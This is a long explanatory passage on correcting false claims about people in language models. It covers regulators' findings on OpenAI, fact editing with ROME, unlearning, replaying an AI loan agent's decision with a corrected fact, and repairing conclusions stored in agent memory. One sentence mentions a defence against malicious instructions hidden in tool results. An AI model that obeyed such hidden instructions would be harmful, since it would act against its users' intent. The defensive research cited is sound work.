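The fullest account of how OpenAI handles such requests comes from a joint investigation by Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) explains that they studied GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired. OpenAI first has to verify that the information relates to the person asking, for example through her email address or phone number. It then checks whether the model produces the claim and considers the circumstances, including whether she is a public figure.

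If OpenAI agrees that the claim is false, it may try to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. If that isn't possible, it adds her name or other verified details to a blocklist. Filters then check users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers against the list and stop ChatGPT from answering questions about her.

OpenAI neither corrects nor blocks information that it can't tie to one person. This is worst for people with common names, who are also more likely to be harmed by a claim about somebody else. If the model attributes a namesake's bankruptcy to the applicant, the shared name that caused the error may also prevent her from getting the claim blocked.

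Blocking every answer about someone to correct a birth date removes far more than the error. OpenAI has since told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it can block single details about a public figure and leave the rest. That would probably have stopped ChatGPT from giving the wrong birth date for Schrems, but a filter can't supply the right one. It can also miss a question that identifies the person by job and employer rather than by name. A lender that uses the same model through another product may not have ChatGPT's filters.

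The Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May 2024 and concluded in September that it could not decide the case alone. The Irish Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the complaint as pending two years and five months after the filing.

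### How ROME edits a fact

Editing the weights could correct a claim wherever the edited model runs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced a well-known early method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). The editor states a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, then replaces the object. To correct an applicant's date of birth, for example, the editor might enter the applicant as the subject, date of birth as the relation and 3 March 1985 as the object, then change the object to 3 May 1985.

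ROME treats one of the model's feed-forward layers as a store of keys and values. The layer multiplies a list of numbers k, the key, by a matrix of weights W to produce another list, the value. The key represents the subject, and the value carries what the model associates with that subject. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) recounts that experiments by Meng and colleagues pointed to early and middle layers as the ones that mattered for recalling facts.

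The edit takes three steps. The software runs the model on the subject's name and records the key k\* that reaches the layer at the end of the name. It then searches for a value v\* that would make the model state the new object, while trying to keep certain other outputs the same. Finally, it changes the weights so that k\* produces v\*. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to another type of model, writes this condition as (W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*, where Δ is the change to the weights. ROME's solution is:

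Δ = (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first bracket is the difference between the value the editor wants and the one the layer produces now. C describes which features are common among the keys in ordinary text, and multiplying k\* by the inverse of C gives less weight to those features and more to the ones that distinguish this subject. The denominator scales Δ so that multiplying it by k\* gives exactly v\* − Wk\*, the change needed to produce the new value. "Rank one" means that Δ is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

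The formula also gives the edit's effect on other people. For another key k, the layer's output moves by the same gap multiplied by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. Suppose keys have just two features, one that all personal names share and one specific to the applicant. Her key is (1, 1) and a stranger's is (1, 0). Without C, the output for the stranger would move half as far as the output for her. If C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the shared feature is much more common, the stranger's output moves only a tenth as far. But a namesake's key could be almost identical to hers, and his output would then move almost as far as hers.

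Meng and colleagues designed ROME to study how models store knowledge, not to correct them on a large scale. It edits one fact at a time and in one direction only, so a model edited to give the applicant's correct birth date might not name her when asked who was born on that date. They also did not investigate numerical knowledge, a serious limitation here because many disputed facts, such as incomes, debts and dates, are numbers.

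### Do edits hold?

After changing a person's birth date in a language model, a developer can test the edit with three questions. The model should give the new date when asked for her birth date in different words, and an age that fits the new date when asked how old she was in 2010. Its answer about her brother's birthday should stay the same.

An edit can fail by changing too few of a model's answers or too many. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes models that repeat the edited fact whatever the question. It also explains why edits often fail to change facts that follow from the edited one. A model answers a two-step question partly by looking up one fact in an earlier layer and the next in a later layer. If the edit puts the first fact in a later layer than the second, the model has already passed the second fact's layer by the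 time it retrieves the first.

The paper proposes writing the same fact into several layers. This raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 96%, which implies a rise from about 16% to 32%. The edited models still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong, and the method made the edits less specific and the models' text less natural.

Many edits in a row can damage the whole model. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier methods performed far worse after 4,000 edits, and that the models' other abilities tended to decline as edits accumulated. The paper's own method, MOSE, largely preserved those abilities. But MOSE did badly when *ManiEdit* (2026) tested it on edits written as ordinary text rather than short facts. On three language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is acceptable English,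 the model edited with MOSE lost much of its accuracy by 200 edits and nearly all of it by 500. With two other methods, accuracy fell almost to zero within 100 edits. Guessing would have scored around half, which suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers.

ManiEdit's own method kept the model close to its original accuracy for all 500 edits. MOSE's failure may be partly due to the different kinds of edits, but it is still a good reason to wait for outside tests of ManiEdit. The method based on background stories also remained stable and lost no accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but that experiment added its edits in only five batches.

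Even 4,000 edits is a small number for a system that holds facts about the public. At Equifax's rate of about 765,000 disputes a month, disputes about a model would reach that number in under four hours. The developer would also have to keep a list of corrections and retest them on every new model.

### Unlearning and the training data

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on a text or learned a claim. That may be all the applicant needs for the bankruptcy, since nothing has to replace it. It's less useful for a birth date, because the model would still need to learn the correct one.

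Suppose a model gives one wrong date with probability 0.60, the true date with probability 0.05, and other wrong dates the rest of the time. If unlearning removes the most likely date and leaves the others in the same proportions, the probability of the true date rises only to 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5%, so seven out of eight answers would still be wrong. The developer would have to teach the model the true date or train it to reply that it doesn't know. A test should therefore check whether the model still makes the deleted claim and what it says instead.

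OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that "reverse-training" a model to delete information is not currently feasible. It explained that each training step depends on all the earlier ones, so the influence of one text spreads across billions of weights, and that it has no record of which text changed which weight. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can undo the effect of a single text, but a weaker argument against correcting a claim, because the editing method ROME changes a model's answer without tracing it to the training text. The main obstacles to editing are its side effects and its failure to update related facts.

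The most thorough approach is to remove the false text and train a new model, but this is slow and expensive. It also often failed in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments with small models. Removal doesn't help if the model made up the claim, because there is no false text to remove.

OpenAI instead filters the data for future models, using newer software that detects and masks details such as names and phone numbers before training. This could prevent many errors about private individuals, but the company keeps the unfiltered data, and masking does not correct existing models. Some data may also remain after a user deletes it. OpenAI said that it separates the conversations it uses for training from users' accounts and stores them for up to three years.

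### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and web search

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with no criminal record and no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the right number of sons. Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. In March 2025, noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with the Norwegian data protection authority, asking it to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (noyb, 2025).

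By then ChatGPT had started searching the web when people asked about a person and had stopped repeating the story, as noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges. Searching adds documents to the prompt, which is the easiest kind of correction in the table and does not change the model's weights. noyb warned that the false data might still be in the model and that nobody could be sure of erasing it without retraining the whole model.

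OpenAI has since made web search part of its correction process. After someone asks for a correction, it can make ChatGPT more likely to search for current information when a prompt concerns that person. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5-Thinking, an older model, the error rate in short biographies was 1.0% with browsing and 3.7% without. Those biographies were of notable people, though, and a search may find no accurate page about a private person. The Canadian regulators also found that GPT-4 with browsing disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 without it.

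noyb had argued that the Norwegian authority should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office had no real say over the model. The Irish commission took the lead anyway, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026. The commission may first have to decide whether the false story counts as Holmen's personal data. Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026), in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argue that this depends on whether such a statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's story looked factual, with a place, a date and a sentence.

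### How accurate does a chatbot have to be?

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A task force of European data protection authorities decided in 2024 that such measures help people interpret the output but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*.

Under Canada's federal law, information must be as accurate as its purpose requires. The regulators therefore expected less accuracy from a chatbot drafting a wedding speech than from one helping to assess a job or housing application. They found that OpenAI had never measured how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about people. In OpenAI's later tests of other models without web access, accuracy on questions about individuals averaged 41% and ranged from 15.5% to 70%.

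The federal commissioner accepted that web search, blocking and OpenAI's other measures now give people an adequate way to correct ChatGPT's answers about them, and considered the complaint conditionally resolved. noyb argues that a company can't just hide false data, because the GDPR also covers data the company processes internally. If Holmen mainly fears what his neighbours might read, a reliable change in ChatGPT's answers would remove most of the harm. The loan applicant has more reason to side with noyb, since the lender may run the same model without web search or a filter.

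Quebec's law requires a business to ensure that personal information is accurate when it uses the information to make a decision about someone, and to keep that information for at least a year afterwards. The provincial regulator saw no evidence that ChatGPT had used false information in such decisions, so it made no finding on accuracy. A Quebec lender that refused the applicant over the invented bankruptcy would itself be responsible for the error, even if it could not correct the model.

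## How can an AI agent's decision be re-run with one fact changed?

Suppose the lender hands the whole application to an AI agent. The agent reads the applicant's payslips, looks up her credit report, emails her employer if something is unclear, and approves or refuses the loan. With her income recorded as $4,000, it refuses. If the lender corrects her income to $6,000 and runs the agent again, an approval might have nothing to do with the correction, because an agent can reach different decisions from identical facts.

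In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about product documentation, running it ten times on each of 739 questions. It found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions but every time for only 50.9%, so for nearly one question in five the result depended on the run. When two runs gave different answers, the difference most often began with their searches, and in a fifth of cases with how many searches the agent launched at the start. In 185 pairs, both runs took the same steps and still contradicted each other on the facts. On one expense claim in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work, the same model scored 0.80 out of 1 in one run and 0.10 in another.

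An agent's average success rate can stay stable between runs even when its individual decisions change. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), another test of agents, the success rates of two models had standard deviations of only 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points over three complete runs. That stability may reassure a company choosing a model, but it doesn't show that an applicant would get the same decision twice. If each of 10,000 applicants had a 50% chance of approval on every run, the overall approval rate would rarely move by more than a percentage point between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found something similar in 60,000 runs of coding agents, reported in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. One agent solved 34.4% of its tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Over five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of them at least once and only 15.5% every time.

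### One refusal, three percentages

Suppose the agent refuses the applicant with probability 0.7 when her file lists an income of $4,000 and with probability 0.4 when it lists $6,000. In the first run, which used the wrong income, the agent refused her.

The agent approves the applicant in 60% of re-runs with the correct income, but it would also approve her in 30% of re-runs with the wrong income. Half of her 60% chance therefore comes from re-running the decision, not from correcting the income.

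A replay instead keeps the random draws of the first run and changes only the income. For example, the agent might draw a number between 0 and 1 and refuse the loan if the number is below its refusal probability. That probability was 0.7 in the first run, so the number must have been below 0.7 for the agent to refuse her. With the correct income, the probability falls to 0.4, so she would have been approved if the number was between 0.4 and 0.7. The chance of that is 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%. If the lender stored the number, the replay can replace this estimate with a definite yes or no.

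The table follows 100 applicants in her position. The agent approves 30 of them on the wrong income and refuses 70.

| What the lender does for the 70 | Approved later | Approved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 |
| Fresh run, wrong income | 21 | 51 |
| Replay, correct income | 30 | 60 |
| Fresh run, correct income | 42 | 72 |

If the lender had used the correct income from the start, the agent would have approved 60 applicants. The replay gives the same total, but the fresh run approves more than 60 because everyone the agent refused gets another chance to be approved.

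If the applicant complains that the lender's mistake caused the refusal, the replay shows whether she is right. A fresh run would also reward people for finding harmless errors. Someone with a misspelled street name, which has no effect on the refusal probability, would have a 30% chance of approval in a fresh run and no chance in a replay.

But the replay repeats her unlucky random draw. The agent approves 60% of people with her true facts, so it is little consolation to learn that she would have been among the other 40%. Under the epistemic standard of Freiesleben and colleagues, the right decision depends on her true features, and a random number isn't one of them. A lender applying this standard would run the agent many times and follow the majority decision. It would then almost always refuse her on $4,000 and approve her on $6,000. It would have to treat every applicant this way, though,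 and a few runs wouldn't be enough, because even with the correct income, the majority of three runs would refuse her 35% of the time.

Experiments also suggest that majority voting does little to improve agents' accuracy. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early mistake often led several runs to the same wrong answer. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better. For three of the models, those answers were right 87–88% of the time and covered 54–62% of the questions. A lender could approve or refuse when three runs agree and send the other cases to a person, as it might when scoring models conflict. With the correct income, the three runs would disagree about this applicant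 72% of the time, so a person would probably decide her case.

### Keeping the random draws

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it then picks one at random. Gumbel-max sampling is one way to pick. The software draws a random number U for each token from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability P. It chooses the token v with the highest total:

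token = argmax over v of (ln P(v) + U(v))

This selects each token with exactly its assigned probability. It also separates chance, which is in U, from the facts, which affect only P. To replay a choice, the software keeps U, recomputes P with the corrected fact, and picks again. The example below replays the loan decision as a single choice between two words.

| Word | Stored noise | Total with $4,000 | Total with $6,000 |
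|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 | −0.36 + 0.5 = 0.14 | −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 |
| Approve | 0.9 | −1.20 + 0.9 = −0.30 | −0.51 + 0.9 = 0.39 |

The refusal becomes an approval. If the noise had been 1.5 for "refuse" and 0.2 for "approve", both versions would have ended in refusal.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) builds a replay method on this formula. The method stores the state of the random number generator at every token and uses it to regenerate the noise when needed. Each state takes 16 numbers in one common software library. Starting the generator from the same seed isn't enough, because a change in the length of the text can leave it at a different point.

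The method has a property called counterfactual stability, which means the replay switches to another token only if the change raised that token's probability relative to the original token's. So if the wrong income had been too high, and correcting it made refusal more likely, the replay would always refuse her again, whereas a fresh run might approve her by chance.

Other samplers can have the same probabilities and give different replays. For example, a sampler could refuse on $4,000 when its random number is below 0.7 and on $6,000 when the number is above 0.6. It would still refuse 70% and 40% of the time, but the correction would reverse 0.6 / 0.7, or 86%, of the refusals. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that the answer depends on how the sampler works. With two possible outcomes, Gumbel-max gives the lowest figure consistent with the two refusal rates. If the lender used Gumbel-max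 for the original decision, the 43% follows from its own software. If it used something else and adopts Gumbel-max only when she complains, it is choosing the assumption least favorable to her.

Even with the same noise, a small change can alter much of the text that follows. Chatzi and colleagues changed one token in each of 4,000 outputs from two small models and regenerated the rest. Reusing the original noise kept the new text closer to the original than fresh noise did, but the two weren't identical. In one story, renaming the captain from Lyra to Maeve barely changed the next sentences but later turned a sad ending into a happy one. Correcting the spelling of an applicant's name could change a decision for no good reason too. A replay would show that the correction caused the change, but not that the new decision was better.

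But replay can reveal effects that group averages miss. The researchers had a model invent census records, then changed each person's sex and replayed the rest of the record. The invented men and women had the same median income, but most of the men would have earned the same or less if they had been women.

### When the same word means something else

Keeping the original noise makes the original word more likely, but not always the original decision. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text-game agent that meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face the animal. A replay with the old noise favours option 2, so the agent that was cautious with the bear becomes more likely to act recklessly with the lion. The same could happen to a loan agent that picks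 from a numbered list if the correction reorders the list.

Their alternative method labels each action by its meaning, such as cautious or bold, and carries over the label rather than the token to the new situation. It needs only samples of the model's output, so a lender could use it with a commercial model without access to the model's noise. Somebody has to choose the labels, though, and if they are too broad, the replay ignores differences that matter to the applicant.

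A lender that didn't store the noise can try to infer it from the text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives an algorithm for this, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing. It infers noise that would have produced a given text, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays the noise to get a similar text of a different standard. But Pona and colleagues note that many sets of noise fit the same text. For the loan applicant, inferred noise therefore gives the 43% again, not the definite answer a log would have given.

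### Replaying the world around the agent

The replay described so far covers only what the model writes, but an agent also acts, and the results depend on its surroundings. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) extends the method to include those results. In its experiments, an operator tells an agent built on Llama 3 8B how to set up a 5G base station. The agent configures the network, which runs for a few seconds, and then reports the speeds and delays. The operator wants to know what the agent would have reported after a different request.

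| Step | In the 5G experiment | For a loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt | Ask for a different number of users, for example | Replace $4,000 with $6,000 |
| Recover the noise | Read the model's noise from the log and infer the network's from its behaviour | Read the model's noise from the log and infer what shaped the replies it received |
| Replay the actions | Generate new settings with the old noise | Generate new searches and emails with the old noise |
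| Simulate the environment | Run the new settings through a simplified simulator | Predict the replies to the new searches and emails |
| Write the new report | Generate it with the old noise | Generate the new decision with the old noise |

The second step is the difficult one because nobody records the chance events in a radio network. Farzaneh and colleagues ran their simulator many times with known chance events and trained a neural network to infer those events from the results.

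A test compared the replay with a fresh run on the network and a fresh run on the simulator. The correct answer came from running the network again with the new request and the original random seed. The replay's average error for data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for the fresh network run and 0.33 for the fresh simulator run. GPT-4 then judged which of the three reports was closest to the correct one, choosing the replay in 92 of 100 cases and the fresh network run in the other 8.

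The comparison's design favours replay, because the correct answer also kept the original seed. It is good evidence that replay can reconstruct what would have happened under the same conditions, but it doesn't settle whether a person should get that outcome. The "real" network was also a detailed simulation, and replay became less accurate when its simulator was less realistic. Replaying a loan agent's decision may mean simulating whether an employer answers an email, and no lender has a good simulator for that.

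Farzaneh and colleagues also describe a second version of the method, which produces a set of possible reports by drawing repeatedly from the plausible noise. It keeps each report that scores well and isn't too similar to those already kept, and it stops once one is good enough. The method sets the thresholds for these checks using past cases with known answers. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of those cases, the set will lack an acceptable report in at most a fraction ε of new cases. If no thresholds achieve this, the method returns nothing.

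The guarantee is nearly useless for a yes-or-no loan decision, because a set containing both "approve" and "refuse" always includes the right answer. It would be more useful for an interest rate or a credit limit. It also holds on average across cases, not for any one applicant, and the lender would need past cases in which it knew what would have happened otherwise.

### Restarting from a logged step

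A simpler kind of replay needs only the agent's log. The lender finds the step where the wrong income first appeared, keeps everything before it, corrects the income, and lets the agent continue. The two runs are identical up to the correction, but after that the agent makes new random choices unless the lender also saved the random noise from the original run.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, used this approach to measure which documents matter to a search agent. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,000 questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia passages. The agent could search up to four times and saw up to ten paragraphs after each search. The researchers deleted each paragraph it had read, one at a time, and re-ran the episode from the step where that paragraph appeared. They analysed 23,322 deletions, scoring each by its effect on the final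 answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns.

An agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search found a paragraph that named her, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A reader given only that paragraph couldn't have answered the question, but the agent needed it to know whose party to look up. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such documents bridge evidence. By their count, 35.7% of the paragraphs were useless to a reader on their own, but deleting them made the agent do worse. How much a paragraph helped a reader was almost uncorrelated (−0.026) with how much it helped the agent.

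The 35.7% figure may be too high. The researchers point out that only 3.3% of the paragraphs helped a reader on their own, so nearly every paragraph whose deletion did harm counted as a bridge. When they judged usefulness by search rankings instead, the figure was 27.2%. A bigger problem is that deleting a paragraph made the final answer slightly better on average. Some of the harmful deletions may therefore have only sent the agent down a different path, which could as easily have been a better one. Replaying the same step with nothing deleted would show how often the agent changes path anyway. A separate result supports the idea of bridges more directly. Names that distinguished relevant paragraphs from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant paragraphs.

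A wrong fact can affect a decision indirectly, by changing what the agent does along the way. Suppose an agent reviewing a loan application reads an old payslip and takes the applicant's former employer for her current one. It emails that company, gets no confirmation that she works there, and refuses the loan because it couldn't verify her income. The stated reasons may never mention the former employer, and a test of which passages influenced the final answer could also miss it. Re-running the agent from the step where it read the payslip, with the employer corrected, would catch the error.

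Other researchers use step-level replay to fix or train agents. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run, re-executes the later steps, and searches for the smallest change that turns failure into success. Its software logs which earlier results each step referred to, which would help a lender find the steps that used the wrong income. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) restores a saved copy of the agent's environment, changes one action, and continues the run. This works for coding agents because a computer can copy its own files, but a lender can't restore an employer's inbox to its state in March.

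### What breaks a replay

The saved log is useful only while the new run stays close to the old one. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, had an agent carry out tasks on live websites, then removed the link or button it had chosen first and ran it again. At the next step, the new run chose the same action as the original in only 28% of cases. By then the two runs were also on quite different pages, with a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical. Removing the chosen action forces the agent to act differently, so correcting an income figure would probably change the run less. But *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) warns that small differences in what a tool returns can make runs diverge, even if the model makes no random choices.

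Some agents also take different steps when re-run with no facts changed. In Mehta's ten runs per question, Llama 3.1 70B took an average of 4.2 different sequences of actions, and on about half of the questions its runs first diverged at the second step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did so on only 4–6% of questions. All three are older models. Two runs can also use the same tools in the same order but request different things, a distinction that *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) makes. For instance, both might search court records, but only one might spell the applicant's name correctly.

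When the new run makes a search that the old one didn't, the log won't contain a reply to it. The lender can send the search to the live system, but a credit report from September may list debts that didn't exist in March. It can also search an archived copy of the data, if it kept one. Otherwise it has to invent a reply or stop the replay. For searches that both runs make, the lender should reuse the saved reply, changing only the wrong fact.

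Some actions can't be repeated in a replay. If the first run emailed the applicant's employer, the replay shouldn't email them again, and a second credit check could leave another mark on her file. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in tool results, avoids this by feeding the agent saved results and recording the action it would take next without carrying it out. It does this several times with the original result and several times with a cleaned one, then compares the actions. A lender could do the same with two versions of a payslip. But this method tests only one step at a time. If the changed payslip led the agent to write a different email, no one would know how the employer would have replied.

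The model that made the decision may no longer be available. A lender that rents a commercial model can't keep a copy, and providers retire old versions, as OpenAI did with the ones the Canadian regulators studied. The lender can still run the current version with the wrong income and then the corrected one, as with a scoring model, but that shows only whether the error changes the new agent's decision.

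### Why temperature zero isn't enough

Even if the lender sets the model's temperature to zero, the same prompt often gives different outputs, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so in theory the output should be the same every time.

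Bjarnason and colleagues still found differences between runs at temperature zero, though the differences started later. For one agent, the median position of the first difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th. In one pair of runs, a model wrote the same 93 tokens while planning how to fix a program, then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run, it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved the task.

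The cause is how computers round numbers. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes this dependence on the batch as a common source of the variation. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the amount of other traffic at that moment can determine which one the model picks. Storing the Gumbel noise doesn't prevent this, because the software adds the noise to slightly different probabilities.

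Engineers can remove the effect by using calculations that don't depend on the batch, but this slows the server. Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model this way, while the server handled about 61.5% less work, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Another team cut the loss to about 34%. In tests for *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer slowed its whole batch by 56%. The paper suggests this may be why such methods were largely limited to debugging and verification, and it proposes checking and redoing only the requests that need it. *CoRun* (2026) tries to keep the faster calculations by controlling how the server groups requests. *Vosti* (2026) adds that repeatable outputs require the scheduler and the cache of earlier results, not just the calculations, to behave the same way each time.

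A lender has to pay to make every decision repeatable from the start, because the original decision has to be repeatable as well as the re-run, and the lender doesn't know in advance who will contest one.

### How many runs show that the error mattered?

If an exact replay is impossible, the lender can run the agent many times on each version of the file and compare the refusal rates. A single run of each version is weak evidence of the changed fact's effect. If the agent refuses with probability 0.7 given the wrong income and 0.4 given the correct one, there is only a 42% chance that the wrong income leads to refusal and the correct one to approval. There is a 46% chance that both runs give the same decision, and a 12% chance that the wrong income leads to approval and the correct one to refusal. Even with ten runs of each, there is a 12% chance that the wrong income produces no more refusals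 than the correct one.

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs needed on each version:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal probabilities, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the result is 3.78 / 0.09, or 42 runs on each version and 84 in total. Smaller effects require many more runs. The lender would need 10 runs on each version if the correction cut the refusal probability to 0.1, but 356 if the correction cut it only to 0.6.

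Testing a whole system takes fewer runs than testing a single decision, such as one on a loan application, because each run covers many tasks instead of giving one yes or no. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that nine runs of their 500-task test can detect a two-point improvement.

Repeated runs can be affordable. In Mehta's experiments, three runs on a question cost between $0.03 and $0.15, so 84 runs would cost between $0.84 and $4.20. A loan agent would take more steps, but even at a dollar a run, the $84 total would be small compared with a mortgage, though perhaps not compared with a small credit card limit.

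The lender needs even fewer runs if it uses the same noise for both versions in a pair and new noise for each pair. In that case, 30% of the pairs should switch from refusal to approval, and none should switch the other way. Nine pairs give a 96% chance of at least one switch. If the replay is exact, any switch must come from the correction. These pairs show that income affects the agent's decisions, but the lender needs the noise from the original run to tell whether it decided her case.

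### What the lender has to log

An agent needs a longer log than a scoring model does, because its later inputs depend on its earlier actions.

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, including the lender's own instructions | Continuing from any step with one fact changed |
| Every tool call and its full reply, with the time | Reusing March's replies in September |
| The agent's saved notes as they stood before the run | Starting from the same memory |
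| The exact model version and its settings | Running the same model, or knowing that it is no longer available |
| The generator's state at each token | Keeping the original random draws |
| Copies of the databases that the agent searched | Answering searches that the first run didn't make |
| A list of actions that affected the outside world | Keeping the replay from repeating them |

A lender that rents its model can keep most of these records itself, but the provider normally holds the generator's states. The lender would have to negotiate for them when it buys the service, or settle for repeated runs. Correcting the income also does not change any conclusions in the agent's saved notes.

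Before relying on a replay, the lender should re-run the decision with the wrong income of $4,000 still in place, as it would when testing a scoring model's records. If the agent now approves her, an approval at the correct income of $6,000 would be little evidence that the error caused the original denial.

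## Which earlier conclusions must be redone when a fact is corrected?

Suppose the lender's agent saved three notes from the applicant's old payslip in March: she earns $4,000 a month, her debt-to-income ratio is 45%, and she cannot afford a mortgage. If the lender corrects only the first note in September, the agent may still use the third to refuse her a smaller loan. Replaying the March episode would not change the saved notes.

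The ratio and the judgement about the mortgage are derived conclusions, which an agent works out from earlier facts and stores for reuse. To correct them, the lender needs a dependency record, a log of the facts each conclusion depends on.

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured how much outdated conclusions harm a model's answers. They corrected a fact in the model's memory, kept a conclusion drawn from the old version, and asked questions that depended on it. Over 462 questions, accuracy was 0.907 with the outdated conclusion in memory and 0.996 without it. Accuracy was 0.991 when an unrelated statement of the same form and length replaced the conclusion, so the damage came from the content, not the extra text.

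Labelling the old information as invalid may not stop a system from using it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems for agents and found that all five sometimes allowed withdrawn facts to be used.

### Truth maintenance, provenance and views

Computer scientists worked on versions of this problem long before language models. A truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, stores a justification with each belief and withdraws the belief if its justification fails. Database provenance records which entries produced a query's result. Incremental view maintenance keeps stored query results, such as a table of each customer's total debt, up to date by recalculating only the parts that a change affects.

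*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) applies these ideas to agents and recommends keeping the source, version and reason behind each stored claim. But dependencies are harder to track in agents. A database can log exactly which entries a query read, whereas an agent writes free text and may not record its reasons. *PACMI* (2026), which describes itself as a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language, still takes its dependency links from annotations and leaves extracting them from the text to future work. Rebuilding is also less certain because, as *MemShift* (2026) points out, the older methods benefit from deterministic rebuilding, which agents usually can't offer.

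It is also unclear what a dependency record should contain. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that influenced it. If the agent read the payslip and then searched for the applicant's lease, the payslip may have prompted the search, but it doesn't support the conclusion that she rents her home, so correcting her income gives no reason to redo that conclusion. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests the whole chain from source to final action. The survey also found few systems that report protecting their logs against tampering, which matters to an applicant whose case depends on a log the lender keeps.

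### Dependent, changed or wrong

When a fact is corrected, only the conclusions whose stored answers are now wrong need repair. Chae and colleagues distinguish these from two other groups that repair methods often treat as the same: conclusions that depended on the fact when the agent formed them, and conclusions whose right answer changes with the correction.

The groups differ partly because agents make mistakes. All four conclusions below depended on the applicant's income. Her debts are $1,800 a month, and the limit on her debt-to-income ratio is 43%.

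| Stored conclusion | Right answer at $4,000 | Right answer at $6,000 | Agent's stored answer | Needs repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her ratio is over the limit | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| She earns the $3,000 minimum for an account | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| She could add a $200 monthly card payment | No | Yes | Yes, by mistake | No |
| She earns the $3,500 minimum to guarantee her brother's lease | Yes | Yes | No, by mistake | Yes |

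The correction changes the right answers about the ratio and the card payment. The agent's original answer about the card payment was wrong, but it happens to match the new right answer. Its answer about the lease was wrong before the correction and still is.

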